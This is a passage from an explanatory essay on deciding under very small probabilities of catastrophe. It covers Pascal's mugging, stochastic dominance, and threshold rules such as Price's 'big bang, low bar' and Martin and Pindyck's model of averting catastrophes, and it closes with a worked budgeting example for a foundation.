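The second project ranks higher, even though it is a quarter as likely to succeed and would create a thousandth as many lives. This ranking is a serious objection for anyone who cares about the people themselves, because each new life is just as good for the person who lives it, whatever happened before.

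### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Kosonen summarises a weaker requirement than maximising expected value, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney has explored. People only have to avoid options that are stochastically dominated, and are otherwise free to choose. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. In the last example about the distant planet, the risky option dominated the safe one.

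A rule that forbids only dominated options would, by itself, permit far too much. It would let someone choose to save one life for certain over a 99% chance of saving a million, because the second option has a lower chance of saving at least one life and so doesn't dominate the first. But people are very uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains, and this uncertainty can change which options dominate.

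Suppose someone wants the total number of happy lives in the universe to reach a certain target. Without their help, there is a 50% chance that it will fall short, but only a one-in-a-million chance that it will fall short by exactly one. Adding one life for certain then raises the chance of reaching the target by one in a million. A one-in-1,000 chance of adding enough lives to make up any shortfall raises it by one in 2,000, so the gamble is much better for reaching the target. If the gamble's chance of success were one in a trillion, it would raise the chance by only one in 2 trillion, and the safe option would be better.

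For the gamble to dominate, it must be at least as likely as the alternative to reach every possible target, including very low ones that the universe will almost certainly reach anyway. This is possible only if the probability of extremely bad totals falls very gradually as the totals get worse. Under background uncertainty, people must therefore often accept good bets with moderate odds, but they may still refuse a mugger. This works somewhat like a threshold, except that the cut-off comes from the person's uncertainty about the universe instead of an arbitrarily chosen number.

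The strongest objection is that enough background uncertainty makes even a tiny chance of a huge gain dominate, so the proposal doesn't rule out fanatical choices. Wilkinson uses this result to argue for fanaticism. It also makes ordinary decisions depend on how uncertain people are about remote places they can't affect, an objection also raised against bounded utility. And where neither option dominates, the proposal allows people either to pay the mugger or to refuse.

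### Muggers and long-shot projects

Many people would refuse the mugger but would be more sympathetic to a research project with an equally small chance of success. When the probabilities and stakes are the same, none of the views above implies that rationality requires people to refuse the mugger but only permits them to refuse the project, although that distinction would be convenient.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek defends a different distinction, using two offers with the same expected value. In the first, a shifty man asks for some pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children, and will release it in return for the pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek thinks it is permissible to refuse the first offer but not the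 second.

Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits what people already believe about the weather, while the magic would require them to give up their basic understanding of the world. Kaczmarek first considered letting people ignore anything that would require a large enough change of this kind, but this was too permissive. Suppose someone is evenly split between two theories of physics, and a device in their garage would destroy the world if one of them is true. The rule would let believers in the other theory ignore this risk, because they would have to change their minds about a great deal if the device worked, but nobody should turn it on.

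Kaczmarek therefore counts a possibility as outlandish only if a person hardly believes any of the accounts of the world under which it could happen, and their total credence in those accounts is tiny. On this view, people may ignore outlandish possibilities, however large the stakes. Kaczmarek leaves open whether they must ignore them, but leans towards letting people gamble on them.

This protects people from a mugger who keeps raising the stakes, because eventually the promised reward must involve something fantastic. But "a tiny share of their credence" is also a threshold, which leaves open the earlier questions of where to set it and what to do when many ignored possibilities add up.

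The philosopher Martin Smith makes a related proposal that people can ignore a risk if things would have to go very abnormally for it to happen. Kaczmarek expects Smith would let people ignore the chance of snow as well. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against Smith's version. Smith's reply, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, also suggests ways to develop the proposal.

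Someone could get the convenient answer by requiring people to ignore outlandish possibilities, which Kaczmarek only permits, and using stochastic dominance for everything else. People would then have to refuse the mugger, but could either fund or refuse a long-shot project unless one option dominated the other. Kaczmarek's warlord case would test this combined rule, because with too little background uncertainty the rule would also permit people to refuse the children's medicine.

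The combination would still leave hard cases in research, where a project may be unlikely to succeed for either of two reasons. A search for a new antibiotic among a million soil samples might have little chance of success, but everyone understands how it could succeed. The positronium project can succeed only if the universe has a structure that it probably lacks. Whether the project is outlandish, and whether a donor may, or must, ignore it, both depend on how much credence physicists give to that structure.

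## Dividing effort among many unlikely catastrophes

Someone with a limited budget and a list of several hundred possible disasters has to divide the money somehow, whatever they think about fanaticism or threshold rules. People already spend a lot on preventing some very unlikely disasters, so their current practice is a sensible place to start.

### Precautions people already take

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis argues that people routinely act on chances of about one in a million without anyone accusing them of falling for Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, which Lewis takes to mean between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 typical flights. Failures that lead to a fatal crash are far rarer, and the latest examples Lewis found were from the 1990s. Airlines still guard against this tiny risk with several measures, each of which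 removes only part of it. They use planes that can fly on one engine, train pilots in simulators, and have them plan for an engine failure before every take-off.

| Event | Lewis's estimate of its probability |
|---|---|
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash | Below 1 in a million per flight |
| A building collapses | Perhaps 1 in a million per year, or lower |
| One vote decides an election with n voters | Between 1/n and 10/n |
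| A "planet killer" asteroid hits the Earth | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million per century |

The aviation example is less like the problem of far-fetched disasters than voting or asteroid defence is, because airlines take the same small risk so often. At roughly 100,000 flights a day, a one-in-a-million risk per flight would mean a crash about every ten days, so precautions against it would almost certainly save lives within a few years. By contrast, most voters never decide an election, and people who track asteroids will probably never prevent an impact.

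Lewis accepts that, as with threshold rules, the answer depends on how someone divides up a risk. By a rough estimate, crossing a British road once without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury, but doing so every day for 80 years raises the risk to about one in five. Lewis therefore suggests that a risk deserves ordinary treatment if it reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it. This test is generous, since 200 separate disasters with a probability of one in 100 million each would pass it together.

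People may also be too cautious about some of these risks. Lewis answers that a precaution would then be a mistake because it uses more resources than its expected benefit justifies, and that the small probability alone wouldn't be a reason to reject it.

One reply to Lewis is that a gamble resembles Pascal's mugging when its probability has little support, however large or small that probability is. In an election with 100 times as many voters, each vote is about a hundredth as likely to be decisive, but the result affects about 100 times as many people, so the case for voting stays roughly the same. Similarly, if astronomers could show from their observations that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction, that figure should be included in the calculation, unlike a mugger's figure, which is invented and could be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

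This seems a better guide than a cut-off at one in a million. But some estimates have more support than others, and shrinkage moves a poorly supported estimate towards the prior, not to zero. The cold copper scenario therefore stays on the list with a low probability, and there is no reason to single it out for spending.

### How likely a danger must be to deserve attention

Price proposed the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings about human extinction from AI. Price thought its editors couldn't have had the expertise to rule the danger out.

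The principle depends on comparing the harm done by two kinds of mistake. In an example Price takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency doctors treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. If wrongly dismissing a danger could kill everyone, the person who dismisses it needs a much stronger case than the person who raises it.

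Price uses airlines as a benchmark. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, a risk at that limit still means 800 expected deaths. It is also unclear what counts as one "flight" for a technology that runs all the time. If each day counts as one, a risk of one in 10 million adds up to about one in 2,700 over ten years.

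The obvious objection is Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. Price calls this objection reasonable but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That reply doesn't help with cold copper. Price also argues that decision-makers have to consider the expertise of whoever raises the concern. This rules out the mugger and would have favoured the engineers who warned about *Challenger*'s seals, but experts can also think of far-fetched dangers.

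The principle is easier to defend as a rule for when to investigate than for when to ban something. An investigation usually costs far less than cancelling a project, so it can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of catastrophe.

### Why the value of one precaution depends on the others

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when precautions together take a large share of a society's resources, it can be a mistake to choose them in the usual way, by comparing the cost and benefit of each and paying for all those that pass.

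In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen on a known future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, which is everything people buy and use. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption both now and on that date. Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, so losing a given amount hurts more when people have less.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
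|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best to avert one catastrophe and accept the other. Averting either one alone is worth up to 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test. But averting both is worth only 60%, not 80%. Once society has given up 40% for the first, averting the second is worth at most a third of what is left, which is less than its cost.

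The full model makes the following assumptions:

- Consumption per person grows at a steady rate between catastrophes.
- Each type of catastrophe strikes at random, with a known average frequency, independently of the other types. It can strike more than once.
- Each strike permanently removes a random fraction of consumption.
- Averting one type costs a fixed fraction of consumption for ever.
- A number η (eta) sets how much more a loss hurts when people are poorer. The example above uses η = 2.

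Let w be the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up to avert one type of catastrophe, and τ the fraction that averting it would actually cost. Martin and Pindyck convert these into a benefit B and a cost K, measured in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

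The benefits add up but the costs multiply, so each extra precaution makes the next one harder to justify.

This can happen even if every catastrophe on the list is small. Suppose there are hundreds of them, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Averting 200 would take 95% of consumption. With η = 2, society should avert 17 and then stop, having given up about 23% of its consumption. With η = 4, it should stop after six.

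Starting with the best single precaution and then adding others can also fail. In another example, with η = 2, averting one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Averting each of two others costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to avert only the other two.

Martin and Pindyck also tried the model on seven real threats, using figures they describe as speculative. Averting each threat passed a cost-benefit test on its own. The best plan left out climate catastrophe and earthquakes with η = 2, and bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes with η = 4. Climate catastrophe entered the plan at the higher η because it was rare but very severe, and a higher η gives more weight to severe losses. The model measures harm as lost consumption, so to account for deaths, Martin and Pindyck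 treated a given chance of death as at least five times as bad as losing the same percentage of consumption. Their *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* builds deaths into the model itself.

The ordinary cost-benefit rule still works when the precautions are few and cheap compared with the whole economy. A foundation with $10 million can therefore use it, although its precautions still compete for the same money. The model's result matters more for a government that wants to guard against every catastrophe on a long list.

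Human extinction can reverse the effect, because averting one threat is worth more if humanity is likely to survive the others. Suppose two independent threats each have a 50% chance of killing everybody. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it from 50% to 100%. This difference is negligible for threats with a probability of one in a million.

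### Cheap checks and general precautions

Aircraft makers also have long lists of unlikely disasters. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes how they can decide which to study closely. They first sort possible failures by how bad the effects would be. For a minor failure, an engineer only has to review the design and installation. If a system closely resembles one already in service, showing that the two are similar may be enough. A failure that could bring down the plane needs a very thorough assessment, usually including a calculated probability if the system is complex.

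The numerical limit for these calculations goes back to Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that about a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore limited accidents from system design to a total of one in 10 million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a shared limit was impractical, so they assumed that a plane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each failure once in a billion flight hours.

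The FAA holds that no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. It also doesn't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

For someone with a list of far-fetched disasters, a quick first check is useful if it could change what they do next. The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by deciding after seeing the answer instead of before, so it is zero if they would make the same decision whatever the answer was.

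Another option is to pay for measures that help against many disasters at once. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* divides the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. A danger has to get past all three to cause extinction, so halving its chance of getting past any one layer halves the probability that it causes extinction. Since the first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, the paper recommends spreading a large budget across all three.

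Self-sufficient shelters, for example, could help people survive a pandemic or several years without harvests. They would be useless if cold copper destroyed the planet, so the only defence against that is prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "unseen risk" for a danger that a small group might trigger without realising it, and mention high-energy physics experiments as a possible source. They recommend safety rules for institutions that do risky work, regular searches for new dangers, and reliable ways to get warnings to decision-makers. A single panel reviewing every experiment that goes beyond natural conditions would cover CUORE and hundreds of other entries.

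They don't say how to divide money between risks. Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* argues that such risks should be planned for together, as emergency services already do for smaller disasters, because different disasters often need similar responses. Martin and Pindyck's model can also treat two catastrophes as one if a single policy would avert both.

The main advantage of a general measure is that nobody has to know which danger is real. Reducing each of 200 equal risks by 10% prevents as many expected deaths as eliminating 20 of them. Money spent on a specific precaution is wasted if the real danger is a different one. A specific precaution is therefore worth paying for only when there is evidence for that disaster in particular, as there is for asteroids.

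That evidence can include knowledge of how something might fail, as well as counts of past disasters. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on, but they knew how the seals worked and that the weather would be cold. Price points out that risk managers often have only rough, disputed expert judgements, and have to use them when they can't avoid a choice. A specific precaution can also be reasonable on weak evidence if it is very cheap, or if waiting would make it impossible.

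### An example with 200 hypotheses

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and a list of 200 possible disasters. Each would kill 10 million people and has a guessed probability of one in 10,000. Preventing any one of them would cost $1 million. The foundation could instead save lives in ordinary ways for $5,000 each, or 200 lives per $1 million.

For $10,000, a specialist can spend two weeks checking whether a hypothesis conflicts with known facts. The check rules out 95% of the harmless hypotheses, but also 10% of the dangerous ones. Checking the whole list costs $2 million and leaves about ten hypotheses. A dangerous hypothesis is 18 times as likely to pass the check as a harmless one (90% against 5%), so the probability of each remaining hypothesis rises to about 18 in 10,000. The remaining $8 million pays for precautions against eight of them.

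The table compares this plan with three others that also cost $10 million. It shows the expected number of lives saved.

| Plan | Guesses are right | Guesses are 10 times too high | Guesses are 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions against 10 unchecked hypotheses | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A general measure that cuts deaths from every disaster by 15% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Check all 200, then precautions against 8 survivors | 144,000 | 14,400 | 1,440 |
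| Ordinary lifesaving | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the guesses are right, all three plans for preventing disasters beat ordinary lifesaving. If the guesses are ten times too high, the unchecked precautions are worse than ordinary lifesaving, but checking first is still about seven times better. If they are 100 times too high, the foundation should spend the money on ordinary lifesaving.

About ten hypotheses will survive the checks whether the guesses are right or too high, because nearly all the survivors are false alarms. Even if the guesses are right, there is only about a 1.8% chance that any of the ten is real. The checks therefore won't reveal that the guesses are too high, and the foundation needs another way to test them, such as asking the same people about rare events with known frequencies.

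Information is valuable when it could change a decision, so checking a hypothesis can be worthwhile even when an immediate precaution isn't. Suppose a hypothesis has a true probability of one in 100,000. Taking the precaution immediately would save 100 expected lives, but the same money would save 200 in ordinary ways. The check costs as much as saving two lives. There is about a 5% chance that the hypothesis passes the check, and the precaution would then save 1,800 expected lives, 1,600 more than ordinary lifesaving. On average, the check therefore gains 80 lives, compared with the two its cost could have saved. If the true probability is one in a million, the precaution would save only 180 expected lives even after the hypothesis passed. That is still fewer than 200, so no result would change the decision and the check would be worthless.

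Price's "low bar" can be calculated in the same way.

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Lowest probability that justifies a check | Lowest probability that justifies an unchecked precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 40 million |

The minimum probability that justifies a check is 15 times lower than the minimum for an unchecked precaution. Both minimums fall as the claimed death toll rises, so a mugger could still trigger an investigation by naming a large enough number. A fixed budget for checks limits how much the foundation spends on such claims, but it still has to decide which ones to check first.

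Checking first also depends on whether the specialists can recognise a real danger. If dangerous hypotheses were no more likely than harmless ones to survive the check, the plan would save only 8,000 lives when the guesses are right, compared with 10,000 for the unchecked precautions. The specialists don't have to be very good, since the plan saves more lives as long as more than about 6% of the dangerous hypotheses survive. But they could all miss the same kind of danger, as the engineers who reviewed the collider's magnets probably did. The foundation could test for this by giving them plans from past projects that ended in unexpected accidents, with the names removed, and counting how many they wrongly call safe.
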